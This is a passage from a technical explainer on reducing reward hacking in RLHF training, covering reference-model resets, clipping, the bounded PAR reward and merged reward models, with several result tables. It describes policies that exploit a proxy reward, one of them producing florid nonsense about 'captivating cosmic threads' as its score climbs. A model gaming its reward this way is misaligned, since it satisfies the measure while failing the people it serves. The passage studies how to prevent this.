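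The measured results were much better than this suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the standard of quality. They tuned the penalty separately for each method. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary:

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
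|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference model | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets gained 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and nothing for the fourth. When the researchers plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the starting model for Pythia 1B, resets did better than every fixed penalty they tried, so the advantage did not come from staying closer to that model.

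They then tested this equivalence. After five rounds, a run with resets and *β* = 0.3 should match a run with a fixed penalty of 0.06. At about that point, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as predicted, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Keeping the reference model fixed and lowering *β* each round, so that the ideal optimum always matched that of the run with resets, recovered only part of the difference.

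The researchers think the two methods reach the same proxy reward through different policies. In theory there is a single optimum, but a real model can reach a given reward in many ways. Random noise in the updates tends to move it towards flatter regions once there is little reward left to gain. In the Pythia 1B run, the gradient shrank mainly after the reward had levelled off in each round. The policy became less sensitive to random changes in its weights, and the reward model became more accurate on its responses. Resetting the reference model then anchored the policy in that flatter region. Longer rounds gave better results, which fits this account, although the researchers settled on 200 steps to limit compute.

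*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* offers another reason why resets might help. With a fixed reference model, the policy can improve a lot only if the penalty is weak. The policy may then settle on fairly good responses and make the best ones so rare that it almost never samples them. Resets prevent this by allowing a strong penalty in every round. But the theory assumes that the reward is correct, so it explains how resets could raise the proxy reward, but not why the gold reward differed when the proxy rewards were similar.

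Ackermann and colleagues present explicit gradient regularization as an improvement on resets, but their own results for summaries suggest otherwise. In tests with Pythia 1B, the best win rate for gradient regularization was 58.4%, below both figures for that model in the table. Those tests used one random seed each and may have run for fewer steps. The implementation also mattered a lot, since generating new responses for the second gradient, or moving all the weights instead of only those in the main layers, lowered the win rate by 9 points at the same regularization strength.

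Resetting the reference model can work alongside clipping. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes training a reasoning model with a KL penalty of 0.0001, clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.4, and four updates per batch. The developers reset the reference model when progress stalled or validation scores fell, because the penalty had begun to outweigh the reward. They also cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients. One reset restored performance on programming problems after a sharp drop. The rewards came from automatic checks, so the experiment concerns sustaining training rather than preventing reward hacking.

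*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* treats clipping as secondary to the penalty when the two are combined. The penalty determines the policy each round should reach, and clipping keeps a few responses with very large probability ratios from dominating the estimate. In the paper's analysis, a stronger penalty calls for a narrower clipping range.

### Putting a ceiling on the reward

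Unlike limits on the policy, *reward clipping* changes the reward a hack receives, by replacing any score above a ceiling with the ceiling. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this and similar changes to the reward in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, using PPO to train Google's small Gemma 2 2B model on chat data. With the original reward, hacking began when the proxy reward reached about 6. A fixed ceiling reduced hacking, as did raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1.

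They drew two design principles from these runs. The reward should be bounded, because PPO's baseline network predicts very large rewards poorly, which makes the advantages unreliable. The reward should also rise quickly at first and then level off gradually, because low scores are safer to optimize than high ones.

Their method, preference as reward (PAR), compares each response with *M* responses that the reference model wrote to the same prompt:

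$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this reward is the average probability that a rater would prefer the policy's response to one from the reference model. Raising the response's score from equal to the reference's to one point above it increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from five points above to six increases the reward only from 0.993 to 0.998.

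Subtracting the reference score matters because it starts the policy on the steepest part of the curve. Versions without the subtraction ended with lower win rates. With a bounded curve that rose slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly, the policy learned less early on and hacked the reward later, so a bound alone was not enough. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

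DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained policies with the starting model on AlpacaEval. These are the length-controlled win rates after one pass through the training data and at each run's best checkpoint:

| Method | After one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Reward clipping around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| *ODIN*'s reward model | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 70.0% |
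| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

All the methods reached about the same peak, but PAR stayed near it while most of the others collapsed. (PAR's final result is higher than its best checkpoint's because the researchers chose that checkpoint by its win rate on a different test set.) PAR also held up during a second pass, while rescaling and weight averaging did not. The researchers still expect hacking to prevail eventually if training runs long enough, and describe the benefit as a wider window for early stopping.

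The original reward failed even though every PPO run in the table used ratio clipping with *ε* = 0.2 and a reference penalty of 0.005. The program drew its batches at random from a small store of recent ones, so many updates were off-policy and clipping could act on them. The policy still went from beating the starting model about 70% of the time to almost never beating it. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote florid nonsense about "captivating cosmic threads". Clipping and a weak penalty clearly weren't enough to prevent hacking, though the researchers had tuned the runs to keep the proxy reward rising, which makes hacking more likely.

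Reward clipping probably did poorly because its ceiling moved. The program capped scores at one standard deviation above their running mean, so as the policy learned to hack and the mean rose, the ceiling rose too. Ratio clipping has the same weakness, since it also measures from a point that moves with the policy. A fixed ceiling, or a fixed set of reference responses, doesn't have this problem.

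### How a bounded reward works with limits on the policy

A bounded reward makes a reference penalty more useful. Suppose the reference model gives ordinary answers 99% of the time, good answers 1% of the time and a hack once in a million responses. Good answers score 3 points more than ordinary ones, and the hack scores 20 points more. With PAR, and ordinary answers as the reference responses, the three rewards become 0.50, 0.95 and 1.00. Choose *β* in each case so that the penalty lets the hack gain by the same factor relative to ordinary answers:

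| Response | Reference model | Original reward, *β* = 2 | PAR, *β* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 94% | 1% |
| Good | 1% | 4% | 99% |
| Hack | 0.0001% | 2% | 0.03% |

With the original reward, a penalty strong enough to contain the hack also prevents most of the improvement. PAR removes most of the hack's reward advantage over good answers, so the penalty can be weak enough to let good answers become dominant. This works only because the hack is so rare in the reference model. If hacks were as common there as good answers, they would still make up 72% of responses with PAR.

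Bounding the reward has less effect under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences again. If seven responses score four points above the reference and an eighth, a hack, scores six points above it, PAR gives them rewards of 0.982 and 0.998, but the hack's advantage is still 2.65. Methods that skip the division, such as RLOO, would preserve the effect of the bound.

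Fu and colleagues found no reward hacking under GRPO in their setting, with or without PAR. Win rates fell slightly late in training, but the proxy reward fell too. They suggest that GRPO was more stable because it has no baseline network. If so, part of PAR's large benefit under PPO came from fixing a problem that GRPO doesn't have.

Another approach changes the reward by repairing the reward model, while keeping the usual limits on the policy. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied parts of a small model into eight variants, trained them together on preference data and averaged their weights to form one reward model. They ran PPO with *ε* = 0.2, a reference penalty of 0.01 and four updates per batch. When the policy was trained on an ordinary reward model, the gold reward rose early and then collapsed despite these limits. It reached a higher peak and declined less with the merged model.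 The gold reward model had learned from the same preference data as the proxies, so it may have missed hacks that exploit errors in that data.
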